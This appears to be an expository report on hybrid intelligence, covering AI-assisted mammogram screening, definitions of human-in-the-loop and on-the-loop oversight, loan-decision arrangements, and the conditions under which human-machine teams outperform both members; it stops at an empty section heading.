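# Hybrid intelligence: how decision systems combine human and machine judgement

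## What is hybrid intelligence?

Hybrid intelligence combines human and machine judgement in one decision system, aiming to achieve what neither could alone. The machine is usually a statistical model that has learned from past cases. The human may be an expert, a customer or a stranger paid to do small tasks online. Computer scientists, psychologists, doctors and management researchers study such systems, often under the name "human-AI collaboration".

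### Two readers for one mammogram

Germany's breast screening programme takes four X-ray images of each woman, and two radiologists read them independently. If either finds something suspicious, both meet with a head radiologist in a consensus conference to decide whether to recall the woman for further tests. Between July 2021 and February 2023, radiologists at 12 sites could choose to read the images with AI software from the Berlin company Vara. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports the results.

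The software gives each examination a score between 0 (least suspicious) and 1 (most suspicious), and two cut-offs divide the examinations into three groups. Those below the lower cut-off, somewhat more than half, are tagged "normal" in the radiologist's worklist. Those above the upper cut-off, about 1.5%, are not marked at first. The radiologist reads the images unaided, and if the verdict is "unsuspicious", the software shows an alert, the "safety net", that points to the suspicious region. The radiologist then keeps or changes the verdict. Examinations between the cut-offs get neither a tag nor an alert.

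At least one radiologist used the software for 260,739 women. Its alert appeared 2,233 times and prompted radiologists to change their verdict 1,077 times, and 204 of the women concerned turned out to have cancer. Radiologists also caught cancers that the software missed, finding 20 among the 154,891 examinations it had tagged as normal, or about one in 7,700. They had already helped to train the software by drawing outlines on more than 200,000 images.

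A system's arrangement is who judges, in what order, who sees what, and whose judgement becomes the decision. The same software can be used in several arrangements. According to *Vara wins world's first CE mark for autonomous breast AI* (Constantin, 2026), Vara announced in September 2026 that it had European clearance for an arrangement in which the software reports clearly normal examinations and no radiologist reads them. All other examinations still go to at least one radiologist. Based on the German study's figures, this would remove more than half of the reading work, but also the chance to find those 20 cancers.

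### The definition and its requirements

*Hybrid Intelligence* (Dellermann, Ebel and colleagues, 2019) defines the term as the ability to achieve complex goals by combining human and artificial intelligence. The definition has three requirements. Human and machine must work collectively, so that what one does depends on what the other does. Their results must be better than either could achieve alone. Both must also keep improving by learning from each other. The paper's example is AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, which first learned from the moves of human experts and then defeated world-class players. Its unfamiliar moves changed how professionals play.

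In *A Research Agenda for Hybrid Intelligence*, Akata, Balliet and colleagues (2020) also require the combination of human and machine intelligence to achieve goals "unreachable by either humans or machines". They add that it should augment people instead of replacing them. Their one-sentence definition leaves out mutual learning.

That omission affects whether the mammogram example counts as hybrid intelligence. Vara updated its models three times during the German study but never with data from the study, so the models did not learn from the radiologists' corrections in that period. On a strict reading of the 2019 definition, the system would not qualify, even though its alerts led to 204 cancer diagnoses.

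Prakash and Mathewson (2020), in *Conceptualization and Framework of Hybrid Intelligence Systems*, object to the learning requirement because it would exclude tools like Teachable Machine, with which anyone can train a classifier by supplying examples and checking the output. The person and the machine work together, but the person learns nothing new. Their own definition covers every system that uses both human and machine intelligence at any point in its life cycle. People collect the data for practically every model, so even an ordinary classifier of cat pictures qualifies, and Prakash and Mathewson accept that all existing AI systems do. They welcome this result because it reminds designers to think about people at every stage, but it makes the term too broad to be much use in telling AI systems apart.

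Requiring better results also causes a problem, because if only successful combinations count as hybrid intelligence, no experiment could show it failing. It is more useful to treat better results as the aim. A combination of human and machine judgement then counts as hybrid intelligence if its designers intend it to achieve what neither achieves alone. Whether it does, and whether anyone learns in the process, are questions to settle with evidence.

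### Human in the loop and computer in the loop

Dellermann and colleagues call it human intelligence in the loop of AI when people help the machine, and AI in the loop of human intelligence when the machine's predictions improve people's decisions. The first is better known as "human in the loop", a phrase that authors use in two rather different senses.

Many researchers use "human in the loop" to mean a person who helps train a machine. In *Hybrid Intelligence Systems*, a dissertation on customer service, Wiethof (2022) describes a human in the loop as someone who takes part in the machine's learning, which is especially valuable when there are few training examples. In *The Future of Human-AI Collaboration*, Dellermann, Calma and colleagues (2021) describe human-in-the-loop learning as machine learning that involves people at some point in building a model. People may choose which features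 of the data the model considers, adjust its settings or label its examples.

Some definitions of hybrid intelligence give people a part in the live decision. Prakash and Mathewson allow the human contribution to come at any point in a system's life. One of their cases is Bolt, a system that needs human answers within milliseconds. No person can respond that fast, so Bolt predicts which situations are likely to come next, asks paid online workers in advance what to do in each, and stores their replies. When one of those situations arises, Bolt already has a human answer.

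Someone who labelled images to train a system three years ago cannot stop it from making a wrong decision today. A company could truthfully say that its system has a human in the loop because people helped train it, even if nobody reviews its individual decisions.

In the reverse arrangement, "computer in the loop", the machine offers predictions or feedback, and the person decides and may also learn. Wiethof credits the term to a 2020 work by the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman. An early example is LookOut, a 1999 assistant for Microsoft Outlook. It examined an incoming email and suggested a calendar appointment, which the user could accept or reject.

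From here on, this report uses "human in the loop" broadly, to mean that people contribute to a machine's learning or decisions. "Computer in the loop" means that a machine supports a person's learning or decisions. Other authors call this machine, algorithm or AI in the loop. The German mammogram readers were humans in the loop when they drew outlines on training images, and the machine was a computer in the loop when it raised an alert.

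### Origins

The idea of hybrid intelligence grew out of research comparing human and statistical prediction. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl published a comparison of clinical prediction, in which an expert weighs up a case in their head, with statistical prediction, in which a formula combines the facts. Later research favoured the formula. Dellermann and colleagues write that even very simple statistical models outperform human experts at prediction under uncertainty. Unlike people, machines weigh many factors by the same rule every time.

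The name for the main exception, the "broken leg", also comes from Meehl's debate. Suppose a formula predicts from a man's habits that he will go to the cinema tonight. An observer who knows that he broke his leg this morning should overrule it. Dellermann and colleagues count recognising such cases among the strengths of human experts. But an expert who sees too many exceptions will overrule the formula too often and lose its advantage, so combining the two helps only if the expert can tell real exceptions from imagined ones.

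Meehl had asked whether human or machine judgement predicts better. In 1960 J. C. R. Licklider, a psychologist who became a leading figure in computing, proposed a close partnership between people and computers in his essay on "man-computer symbiosis". People would set the goals, frame the hypotheses and evaluate the results, while computers would do the routine work that prepares a decision.

In human computation, people help computers instead of the other way around. Luis von Ahn's 2005 dissertation, which Prakash and Mathewson credit with bringing the term into modern computer science, proposed using human processing power on problems that computers could not yet solve. The division of work in such systems could change over time. Calendar.help, a service for scheduling meetings, began with human experts doing all the work. Its designers later moved some tasks to online workers, and then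 automated a few of them. By then the service was a hybrid, and the designers expected the human share to shrink further as data accumulated.

### Probabilities and calibration

A classifier is a model that assigns cases to categories, such as "cancer" and "no cancer". Most classifiers first produce a number, which a cut-off turns into a category. If the number is a probability, a value of 0.8 means there is an 80% chance that the woman has cancer.

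Calibration is the match between stated confidence and accuracy. If a machine is well calibrated, 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. A doctor who is 80% sure of each of 100 diagnoses but right about only 60 is overconfident. Calibration matters a great deal when a system combines a human and a machine, because one obvious way to settle a disagreement is to follow whichever is more confident. Under that rule, a machine that reports 90% confidence but is right only 70% of the time would override a radiologist who reports 80% confidence and is right 80% of the time.

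A classifier can be well calibrated and still be useless. The German programme found cancer in 6.2 of every 1,000 women. A program that gave every woman a probability of 0.62% would be almost perfectly calibrated for the cancers found there, but it would not help identify which women had cancer. Some scores between 0 and 1 are also not probabilities. Vara's score expresses how suspicious an examination looks, so a score of 0.8 need not mean an 80% chance of cancer. Eisemann and colleagues write that they "calibrated" thresholds, meaning that they used older data to set the two cut-offs so that about 60% of examinations would be tagged as normal and 1.5% would trigger the alert. This is different from checking stated confidence against accuracy.

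### Augmentation and synergy

Whether a combination works depends on what it is compared with. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) distinguishes augmentation from synergy. Augmentation means that the human and machine together do better than the human alone (T > H). Synergy, which many papers call complementarity, means that together they do better than either the human or the machine alone (T > max(H, M)). Here H, M and T are the accuracy of the human, the machine and the team.

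Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate the difference with an experiment in which people judged, among other things, whether hotel reviews were fake and which category a bird in a picture belonged to. Both tasks used the same interface and pool of participants, and the machine was equally accurate on both.

| Task | Human alone | Machine alone | Together | Against the human | Against the better member |
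|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | +14 points | −4 points |
| Bird pictures | 81% | 73% | 90% | +9 points | +9 points |

On hotel reviews, the team achieved augmentation, because people's accuracy rose from 55% to 69%. It did not achieve synergy, because the machine alone scored 73%. If accuracy were all that mattered, it would have been best to use the machine alone. On bird pictures, the team was more accurate than either the people or the machine alone, so it did achieve synergy. The hotel result still looks like the greater success if the teams are compared only with unaided people.

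Augmentation can still be the right measure where law, ethics or safety rules out full automation, because the practical choice is then between a person with help and a person without it. But a gain over the unaided person cannot prove that the human contribution is worth having, although it is often taken as proof. That would require comparing the combination with the AI working alone, and most experiments do not measure how the AI performs alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, gathered 1,955 comparisons of people with and without generative AI, and only 171 of them included that measurement. In those 171, the combination on average outperformed the human but did worse than whichever of the human or the AI was better alone.

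Two studies of mammogram screening have the same gap, because neither included a group that the machine screened alone. Eisemann and colleagues estimate that screening with the software found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.7 without it. Radiologists chose when to use the software, and some used it mainly for examinations it had already tagged as normal, so the estimate depends on a statistical correction for that habit. A Swedish trial called MASAI avoided this problem by assigning 105,915 women at random. It found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with machine support and 5.0 with standard reading by two radiologists, and machine support cut the reading work by 44%, according to the review *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*. Both results show augmentation, but they can't show synergy without a machine-only group for comparison.

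In *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022) used stored German images to simulate screening by a radiologist alone, by the machine alone and by the two together. On images from two sites that had supplied no training data, a single radiologist reached 87.2% sensitivity (the share of cancers found) and 93.4% specificity (the share of healthy women correctly cleared). The machine alone reached 84.6% and 91.3%. When the machine decided the cases on which it was confident and the radiologist decided the rest, sensitivity was 2.6 percentage points higher than the radiologist's and specificity was 1.0 point higher. This result shows synergy, but it assumes that radiologists accept every confident verdict of the machine. In the German screening programme, they rejected 1,156 of the 2,233 alerts they saw.

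## What arrangements of humans and machines does the literature describe?

Researchers have sorted combinations of human and machine judgement by whether both sides learn, how closely they work together, who is in control, who judges first, how much the machine does and whether a decision can be made without the person. Each scheme has its own terms, so the same system can be described in several ways. For example, a bank's software might recommend a decision on every loan application and then wait for an employee to approve it. The employee is an "overseer" in one scheme and "in the loop" in another, and the software is at level 5 of 10 in a third.

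### Systems in which both sides learn

In 2021 Wiethof and Bittner published *Hybrid Intelligence – Combining the Human in the Loop with the Computer in the Loop*, their review of systems in which people and computers learn from each other. They searched three databases and found 2,098 publications. They first excluded topics such as robots, vehicles, games, security and ethics, along with publications in which human and computer did not interact to learn, which left 586. Of these, they kept the 30 that addressed learning by both the human and the computer, and they found three more by following up citations.

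They derived three patterns from these 33 publications: decision support (25), exploration (four) and integration (four). Decision support has three sub-patterns, which they call assimilation (five), exploitation (12) and explanation (eight).

In assimilation, the person makes an initial decision, the computer responds with a prediction, and the person compares the two. The person may then change their decision, or correct the computer so that it learns. In Luong, Kumar and Lang's experiment on loan applications, for example, a reviewer decides on an application, sees the computer's prediction and accuracy rate, and then makes the final decision.

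In exploitation, the computer produces an output, which a person then uses and checks. In business sales, for instance, the computer analyses large amounts of data, and the salesperson works out what the results mean and what to do next. The computer learns from people confirming, editing or labelling its output, or from what they then do with it.

In an arrangement called explanation, the computer also gives reasons. A text classifier by Kulesza and colleagues shows users why it made a prediction, and users who correct it explain their corrections. Explanations can help beginners most, because a computer that has learned from experts can pass on some of the experts' knowledge.

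In exploration, the computer sometimes shows uncertain results. For example, a database may return records other than the most likely match, because the user's response to them helps clarify what the query meant. Meanwhile, the user tries different queries until one works.

Integration merges human and machine judgements. For example, people and a computer each predict which young startups will succeed, and a weighting formula combines their predictions.

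These patterns overlap. A user might explore a database until a query works and then exploit it. In most of the 33 publications, the person makes the final decision and the computer only recommends.

Some of the examples fit the selection rule only loosely. In the loan experiment, as Wiethof and Bittner describe it, the reviewer may change their mind but the computer stays the same. One measure they list for assimilation is how often people revise a decision after seeing the prediction. This shows that people accept the computer's advice, but not that they have learned anything. Wiethof and Bittner found no consistent set of measures for learning by either people or computers.

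The review covers only a small part of hybrid intelligence because it required both sides to learn. It leaves out decision aids without machine learning, and research that uses people's labels to improve a model but ignores what the people gain. The German mammogram software, as used in the study, would not qualify either. The review also excludes vehicles and robots, a field with a long tradition of research on people who supervise machines. Because so many topics were excluded in advance, the figure of 33 out of 2,098 does not show how rare mutual learning is.

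### Integration, control and order

*AI, Meet Human* (Punzi, Pellungrini and colleagues, 2024) sorts systems by how closely human and machine work together. Its running example is deciding which messages to flag on an online forum. In "human overseeing", the machine judges every message and a moderator accepts the verdict or replaces it. In "learn to abstain", an extra step assigns each message to either the machine or a moderator, and whichever gets it decides alone. In "learn together", the machine and a moderator show each other their reasoning and correct each other over several rounds before they reach a verdict.

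One model in the literature represents the overseer's task as a function, ρ(x, y, z), that returns "accept" or "reject". The message is x, the machine's verdict is y and the moderator's own expertise is z. If z adds nothing and the moderator reads x no better than the machine does, the moderator has no good basis for deciding which verdicts to reject.

Punzi and colleagues also hold that human control increases from each of these arrangements to the next. This is doubtful for the step from overseeing to abstaining. An overseer sees every verdict and can replace any of them, whereas a moderator in an abstaining system never sees the messages the machine handles itself, so closer integration may not bring more human control. The scheme also has no obvious place for a formula that averages two independent verdicts, since neither side checks the other and both contribute to every case.

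*Human-in-the-loop or AI-in-the-loop?* (Natarajan, Mathur and colleagues, 2024) classifies systems solely by whether the person or the machine has control. It reserves "human in the loop" for systems in which the machine decides and people guide it, such as a video recommender whose choices people may correct. In "AI in the loop" systems, a person decides and the machine assists. For example, when a physician prescribes oral steroids for a knee injury, the software might suggest reconsidering because the patient has diabetes. The physician may change the prescription, or reply that the patient is in acute pain and relief comes first. Without the software, physicians could still prescribe and bank employees could still decide on loans, but there would be no human process for recommending videos.

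Whether the machine or the human leads affects how researchers should evaluate a system. They can learn a good deal about a recommender from its accuracy, but they should judge a system that assists a physician by what happens to patients. Natarajan and colleagues add that the two kinds of system are often nested. For example, a machine can lead the well-defined task of checking for drug interactions, within a diagnosis that a physician should lead.

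Their examples show that it can be hard to tell whether the person or the machine is in control. They class fraud detection as automation, with the machine in charge, because the machine flags suspicious transactions and people confirm them. But if the bank cannot block a payment until someone confirms the fraud, the machine is not obviously in charge.

*Human-AI collaboration is not very collaborative yet* (Gomez, Cho and colleagues, 2025) instead classifies exchanges by their order and who starts them. The scheme, as summarised in *Defining and Categorising Human-AI Interactions in Clinical Trials* (Woolley, Collins and colleagues, 2026), is based on 105 empirical studies of AI-assisted decisions. The machine may give its prediction before the person decides ("AI-first") or after the person forms a judgement ("AI-follow"). It may offer supporting information instead of an answer, or help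 only on request. It may lead a dialogue by asking the person for information, or adjust its output to the person's corrections. One side may delegate the decision to the other. A last category covers more complex cases, such as several people or machines working together. Most of the studies used simple forms of assistance, and fewer had each side adapt to the other.

One product can use more than one of these patterns. In the German screening programme, the "normal" tag is AI-first and the safety-net alert is AI-follow.

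An older approach grades how much the machine does. In the 1970s, while working on remotely controlled undersea machines, the engineers Sheridan and Verplank devised a ten-level scale that runs from a person doing everything to a computer acting on its own. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) extended this idea to four functions: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A machine can do most of one function and none of another. The German software, for example, analyses every mammogram, but radiologists choose whether to recall the woman.

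The model was meant to help designers decide what to automate and how far, but its critics doubt that its predictions are good enough for that. Jamieson and Skraaning agree with Kaber that such models may not describe how operators of complex systems behave, so their predictions may not match what happens in practice.

### Necessary or corrective

At level 5 of the scale, the computer carries out its suggestion "if the human approves". At level 6, it gives the person "a restricted time to veto before automatic execution". *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) argues that this step differs in kind from the other eight on the scale. If the person doesn't respond, the computer does nothing at level 5 but acts at level 6.

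They build their definitions on this difference. A person is in the loop of a decision process if the process can never produce an output without that person's contribution. A person is on the loop if the process produces its output by default, meaning when nobody outside the process intervenes, but the person could intervene to prevent, modify or override that output or the process itself. They compare the person in the loop to a gate and the person on the loop to a switch.

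These definitions settle several awkward cases:

- A person who must sign off every decision is in the loop, however routine the signature, because nothing takes effect without it.
- A supervisor who watches carefully and lets a decision pass is on the loop. Their silence did not cause the decision, although they would have stopped a bad one.
- A supervisor who does step in becomes necessary for that one outcome, but remains on the loop of the process as a whole.

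The definitions cover only systems in operation, so they are much narrower than the sense of "human in the loop" introduced earlier. Under these definitions, someone who labelled training images is neither in nor on the loop.

People on the loop can act at three times. Some watch the system as it runs and can stop a decision before it takes effect. Others review past decisions, perhaps in a weekly audit, and can change only future ones. A third group sets limits in advance on what the system may do, and revises them as they see how it behaves. The first group includes anyone who can stop a decision before it takes effect, however long they take to do so. For example, a bank employee belongs to it if the bank holds a day's loan decisions until the employee has had the chance to review them.

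Whether a person is in the loop or on the loop also depends on the decision in question. Baum and Laux describe a self-driving car that needs the driver's confirmation to change lanes but chooses the route unless the driver overrides it. The driver is in the loop for lane changes and on the loop for the route. Emergency braking happens too fast for anyone to correct, but a driver who can adjust its sensitivity beforehand is on the loop for that too.

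The definitions of "in the loop" and "on the loop" fit deferral only if one splits the process in two. Suppose a machine decides most loan applications and hands the difficult ones to an employee. Across all applications, the employee is not in the loop, because many decisions are made without them, and not on the loop, because the difficult applications have no machine decision for them to correct. Once the process is split, the employee is in the loop for the applications they receive and has no role in the rest, unless they can also overrule the machine.

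### Judging separately or through the machine

Baum and Laux add a second distinction, because two people can be equally necessary to a decision and still differ in how much of their judgement is their own. They call it complementary intelligence when human and machine form their judgements separately and then combine them, and hybrid intelligence when the person judges through the machine. The distinction depends on whether the person could, in principle, have formed the same judgement independently. This use of "hybrid intelligence" is much narrower than the usual one and covers only the right-hand column below.

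| | Judges separately | Judges through the machine |
|---|---|---|
| **In the loop** | A judge weighs a reoffending risk score alongside legal reasoning and knowledge of the case | A surgeon operates with an augmented-reality display that shows tissue boundaries the surgeon could not otherwise see |
| **On the loop** | An operator watches a fleet of warehouse robots on a dashboard and steps in when necessary | An intensive-care clinician corrects an alarm system that has, over time, reshaped how the clinician recognises danger |

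The clinician is the least obvious of the four. The alarm system produces alerts on its own, and the clinician can override them, change the thresholds or act on a patient whom the system missed. After long use, however, the clinician has learned to assess risk the way the system does, and does so even when overruling an alert. This makes the clinician a weaker check on the system, because a supervisor's judgement needs to be at least partly independent. The clinician may overlook the same patients that the alarms do.

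The boundary is hard to find in practice. The judge counts as judging separately because they could have reached the same view without the score, but the score may still have affected their decision. Baum and Laux cite an experiment by Green and Chen in which algorithmic risk scores systematically altered people's decisions and sometimes made them worse. Baum and Laux accept that the distinction is a matter of degree and still has to be measured.

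### Does "human in the loop" describe anything?

Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, would prefer to drop the phrase for most decision-making systems. They argue that it reassures people without specifying what the human does, much as "greenwashing" makes a product sound environmentally friendly. They call a typical definition, which requires only human input "at some level", so vague that it is practically meaningless.

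They object partly because most decision systems contain no loop. In the undersea machines of the 1970s, information came from the sensors and instructions went back to the motors, so a person who joined that circuit was in a loop. A decision system draws on many sources, and its decisions do not normally feed back into them. A bank that refuses a loan, for instance, never finds out whether the applicant would have repaid it. The phrase's everyday meaning adds to the confusion, because a colleague who keeps you "in the loop" is giving you information and does not usually expect you to act on it.

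Wilson and colleagues also criticise "computer in the loop", a phrase used in the review by Wiethof and Bittner, among other works. Reversing "human in the loop" may put people back at the centre, but it still suggests a loop and reduces many kinds of combination to one. They make an exception for systems that keep learning from people's feedback, because that process does repeat, though the loop there exists to improve the machine and does not give people oversight of its decisions.

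The definitions by Baum and Laux address some of this. They do not depend on a loop, and they give a company's claim a definite meaning. An outsider could check whether the system still produces a decision when the employee does nothing. If it does, the company's claim to have a human in the loop is false.

Causal definitions of "in the loop" and "on the loop" do not show whether the person makes a difference to the decision. An employee who approves 500 loans an hour without reading them is in the loop. An employee whose estimate has a weight of 1% in a formula also counts, because the formula cannot run without the estimate, even though it will almost never change the result. Baum and Laux say that being in the loop does not amount to oversight, and that a well-prepared supervisor on the loop may protect people better than someone who clicks "approve" every time. The reassurance that Wilson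 and colleagues object to comes from assuming that a person who takes part in a decision also influences it.

It also cannot supply missing facts. Woolley and colleagues had two people and six language models classify the registry records of 15 clinical trials. Agreement was 7.6 out of 8 on whether the AI was a tool, but only 4.1 on whether a human was on the loop, the lowest of any category. For "AI first, human in the loop", the people and the language models reached opposite conclusions on six of the 15 trials. The researchers chose difficult records and used short labels instead of the causal definitions, so the scores may exaggerate the problem. But better definitions would not have settled every case. In one trial, software tailored letters to parents who smoked, based on traces of nicotine in their babies' nappies. Classifying that trial requires knowing whether a health professional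 had to approve the letters before they went out, and this information is not in the record.

Wilson and colleagues suggest describing each arrangement by who takes part, where they come in the process, what they can see, when they can intervene and whether their intervention has any effect. The first four are facts about the arrangement, but establishing whether intervention has any effect requires evidence from the system in use.

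Even a full description of an arrangement leaves out much that may decide whether it works. Turchi, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing the Synergy Gap*, list six elements that designers should consider:

- the setting, including how much time there is and whether people agree on the goal;
- assumptions about how people make decisions, or should make them;
- the people themselves, with their expertise and tolerance of risk;
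- what the machine can do, and whether it can signal uncertainty;
- the interaction, including who takes the initiative and how much information human and machine share;
- the evaluation, which should cover more than accuracy.

Most of the criteria used in the other classifications fall under interaction. The list came from workshops and a reading of current research, so it gives things to check but does not measure how much each one matters.

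### One loan application in five arrangements

Five arrangements cover most of the systems described so far. A formula can combine human and machine judgements; the machine can advise a person, defer difficult cases to them, or decide under their supervision; or the two can learn from each other. A bank could add mutual learning to any of the other four arrangements, and the version below adds it to advice.

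Suppose a bank refuses any loan with more than a 15% risk of default. Its model estimates one applicant's risk at 10%. A loan officer who read the whole file would estimate it at 30%, because a letter in the file says that the applicant's employer is about to close. The model does not use letters. In the deferral arrangement, the model passes the officer only applications that it places between 12% and 18%, so the bank would approve this loan without the officer reviewing it.

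In the terms used by Baum and Laux, the officer is in the loop under the formula, advice and mutual learning, and on the loop under supervision. Under deferral, the officer is in the loop only for the applications that the model hands over, and this is not one of them. The same file and the same two opinions can therefore lead to different decisions:

| Arrangement | Who judges first | Who sees what | Who decides | Result for this applicant |
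|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combination by formula | Either, since they judge independently | The officer sees the file and the model sees its data; neither sees the other's estimate | A formula that averages the two estimates | Refused, at 20% |
| Advice | The model | The officer sees the file and the model's 10% | The officer | Refused if the officer's estimate stays above 15% |
| Deferral | The model | The officer sees only the applications that the model hands over | The model, or the officer for those handed over | Granted, and the officer never sees the file |
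| Supervision | The model | The officer sees the model's decisions and can open any file before the bank pays out | The model, unless the officer steps in | Granted, unless the officer opens the file and stops it |
| Mutual learning | The officer, then the model | Each receives the other's estimate and reasons | The officer, whose corrections the bank later uses to update the model | Refused if the officer is not persuaded; the model may learn to take account of such letters |

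## When can a combination be more accurate than both of its members?

Suppose a doctor and a machine each judge the same 100 X-rays. The doctor is right on 80 and the machine on 85. How much they could gain by working together depends on how often they are wrong about the same X-ray, and the two scores do not reveal that. Here are two possibilities:

| | Mostly different errors | Mostly shared errors |
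|---|---|---|
| Both right | 70 | 78 |
| Only the human right | 10 | 2 |
| Only the machine right | 15 | 7 |
| Neither right | 5 | 13 |
| **Score of a perfect chooser** | **95** | **87** |

Suppose a human gets 80 of 100 cases right and a machine gets 85. A perfect chooser picks the right answer whenever either member has it, so its score is the ceiling for choosing between their answers. It scores 95 if the two share five errors, but only 87 if they share 13. The ceiling can be anywhere from 85, if the human is never right when the machine is wrong, to 100, if they never fail together. If their errors were statistically independent, they would share three and the ceiling would be 97. Real errors often overlap more than that because some cases, such as blurred images, are hard for both.

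### The switching rule

Real choosers are not perfect. Suppose one starts from the machine's answer and sometimes switches to the human's. It switches on a share *p* of the human-only-right cases, which gains points, and on a share *q* of the machine-only-right cases, which loses them. Switching makes no difference where both are right or, if the only answers are yes and no, where both are wrong. In the example with mostly different errors, the result is:

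accuracy = 85 + 10*p* − 15*q*

Suppose a chooser switches from the machine's answer to the human's in a share *p* of the cases where only the human is right, and a share *q* of the cases where only the machine is right. If *p* is 60% and *q* is 20%, it scores 88. If *q* rises to 50%, it scores 83.5, which is worse than the machine alone. The chooser beats the machine only if 10*p* exceeds 15*q*, so *p* must be more than one and a half times *q*. When the human and the machine make mostly the same errors, *p* must be more than three and a half times *q*.

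Let M be the machine's accuracy, *b* the share of all cases that only the human gets right and *c* the share that only the machine gets right. If the combination follows the human in a fraction *p* of the first group and a fraction *q* of the second, its accuracy is M + *bp* − *cq*, and it beats the machine if *bp* > *cq*. If the machine is the better member, this is enough for synergy. If the human is better, the combination must also beat the human, which requires *c*(1 − *q*) > *b*(1 − *p*), meaning that it takes more right answers from the machine than it discards from the human.

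Synergy therefore requires members who err on different cases and a way to tell those cases apart. A chooser that switches equally often on both kinds of case (*p* = *q*) always has an accuracy between the human's and the machine's.

Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) prove this rule in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* without assuming anything about how either member reaches a judgement. They also extend it to cases where a person rejects an answer that both members gave. Such rejections help if they correct more errors than they create.

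They apply the theory to seven clinical studies in which clinicians made a diagnosis, saw the machine's answer and then decided. In a study of knee scans, radiologists kept their own answer in 202 of the 223 cases (91%) where only they were right, but also in 238 of the 284 cases (84%) where only the machine was right, so they hardly distinguished between the two. Their final answers were 77% accurate, against 80% for the machine. In a study of bowel lesions, endoscopists kept their answer in 64% of the cases where only they were right, a lower share than the radiologists, but in just 23% of those where only the machine was right. Their final answers were 80% accurate, compared with 77% on their own and 73% for the machine.

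The machine was the better member in all four studies that found no synergy. Campagner and colleagues call this a "dominance trap" and suggest that a strong machine discourages people from correcting it. But their own counts suggest that clinicians overrode the machine too often. In all four studies, clinicians who were wrong when the machine was right kept their own answer more often than they changed it.

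### Why humans and machines make different errors

A combination can be more accurate than both of its members when one has information that the other lacks, or when both have the same information but use it differently. In *Complementarity in human-AI collaboration*, Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues (2025) call these information asymmetry and capability asymmetry, and test each in an experiment.

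In the first experiment, 101 people estimated the prices of 15 houses, saw a model's estimates and then gave final ones. The model knew each house's street, city, size and number of rooms. One group had only those facts, while the other also had a photograph of each house. The photograph reduced people's average error from $251,282 to $200,510 before they saw the model's estimate, and from $160,095 to $148,009 afterwards. The model's own average error was $163,080, and only the group with photographs beat it by a statistically significant margin. That group's average error was about $15,000 lower than the model's, but it would have been about $62,000 lower if they had always chosen the closer of their own first estimate and the model's.

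The value of combining judgements also depends on information overlap, the share of the machine's information that the human already has. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models this overlap mathematically. Simulations in *A Taxonomy of Human and ML Strengths in Decision-Making* (2022) suggest that when the human and machine have little information in common, it may be better to send each case to one of them than to have both work on it.

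In the second experiment by Hemmer and colleagues, 144 people classified 15 distorted images with help from one of two machines. Both machines were wrong on 26.7% of these images, and people alone were wrong on about 30%. The researchers had trained one machine partly on human answers, to make it better at images that people find hard. With the ordinary machine, the person's own answer was right and the machine's was wrong in 6.4% of cases, and the final error was 24.7%. This happened in 24.8% of cases with the specially trained machine, which had a final error of only 14.6% when combined with human judgement.

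People also captured 58% of the possible gain from cases where only the human was right when they worked with the ordinary machine and 89% with the other, perhaps because the other machine's mistakes were on images that people found easy. Machine errors that differ from people's own may therefore be easier to spot as well as more useful.

The researchers chose the 15 images so that the machines would have equal error rates. On the full set of test images, the specially trained machine was wrong 33.75% of the time and the ordinary one 26.66%. The experiment shows how valuable different errors can be, but it doesn't show that a designer can produce them without making the machine less accurate.

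### When errors differ in size

Under the switching rule, every answer is either right or wrong. Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi (2022), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration*, consider errors of different sizes and a person who may blend the two judgements. They divide cases into types and give each member an average error, or "loss", on each type. They assume that the combined loss on a type depends only on the two members' losses on that type and lies between them, which makes it a weighted average of the two.

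In their example, a doctor and a machine grade the severity of a disease from 0 to 5, and half the patients are of each type. The doctor is off by 0.75 grades on average and the machine by 0.50, but the combined result varies widely:

| | Doctor's loss (type 1, type 2) | Machine's loss (type 1, type 2) | Weight on doctor (type 1, type 2) | Combined loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on the wrong member | 1.00, 0.50 | 0.35, 0.65 | 0.90, 0.10 | 0.79 |
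| Weight on the right member | 1.00, 0.50 | 0.35, 0.65 | 0.25, 0.75 | 0.53 |
| Same weights, larger differences | 1.15, 0.35 | 0.20, 0.80 | 0.25, 0.75 | 0.45 |

Only the last combination achieves synergy. Donahue and colleagues give an exact condition for this, which can be rearranged into a test. For each type, the test takes the machine's loss minus the human's and multiplies the difference by the weight on the human. If the average of these products over all cases is positive, the combination beats the machine. In the last row, type 1 contributes −0.24 and type 2 contributes +0.34, for an average of 0.05, which equals the improvement from 0.50 to 0.45. The switching rule is the special case in which every loss is 0 or 1.

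Synergy is therefore impossible if one member is at least as good as the other on every type of case. The members can still achieve synergy when both find the same type harder. In another example, the doctor's losses are 1.48 on type 1 and 0.02 on type 2, and the machine's are 0.53 and 0.47. Both do worse on type 1, but the combined loss is again 0.45.

Synergy is also impossible in this model if the weight is the same for every type, but this result depends on the assumption that the combined loss lies between the members' losses. Averaging predictions can violate that assumption. If one person guesses 10 too high and another guesses 10 too low, the average of their guesses is exactly right. A fixed weight on predictions can therefore produce synergy, which matters when a formula combines numerical estimates or probabilities.

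Synergy also raises a fairness problem. Donahue and colleagues prove that it cannot reduce the loss on every type of case compared with the human alone, because the machine would then have to be better than the human on every type, which would make synergy impossible. They say that at least one group does worse, but their proof shows only that at least one group does not benefit. Type 2 patients do fare worse in the last row of the table, where the loss on their cases rises from the doctor's 0.35 to 0.46, while a perfect chooser would have left it at 0.35.

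### Cases that a model cannot tell apart

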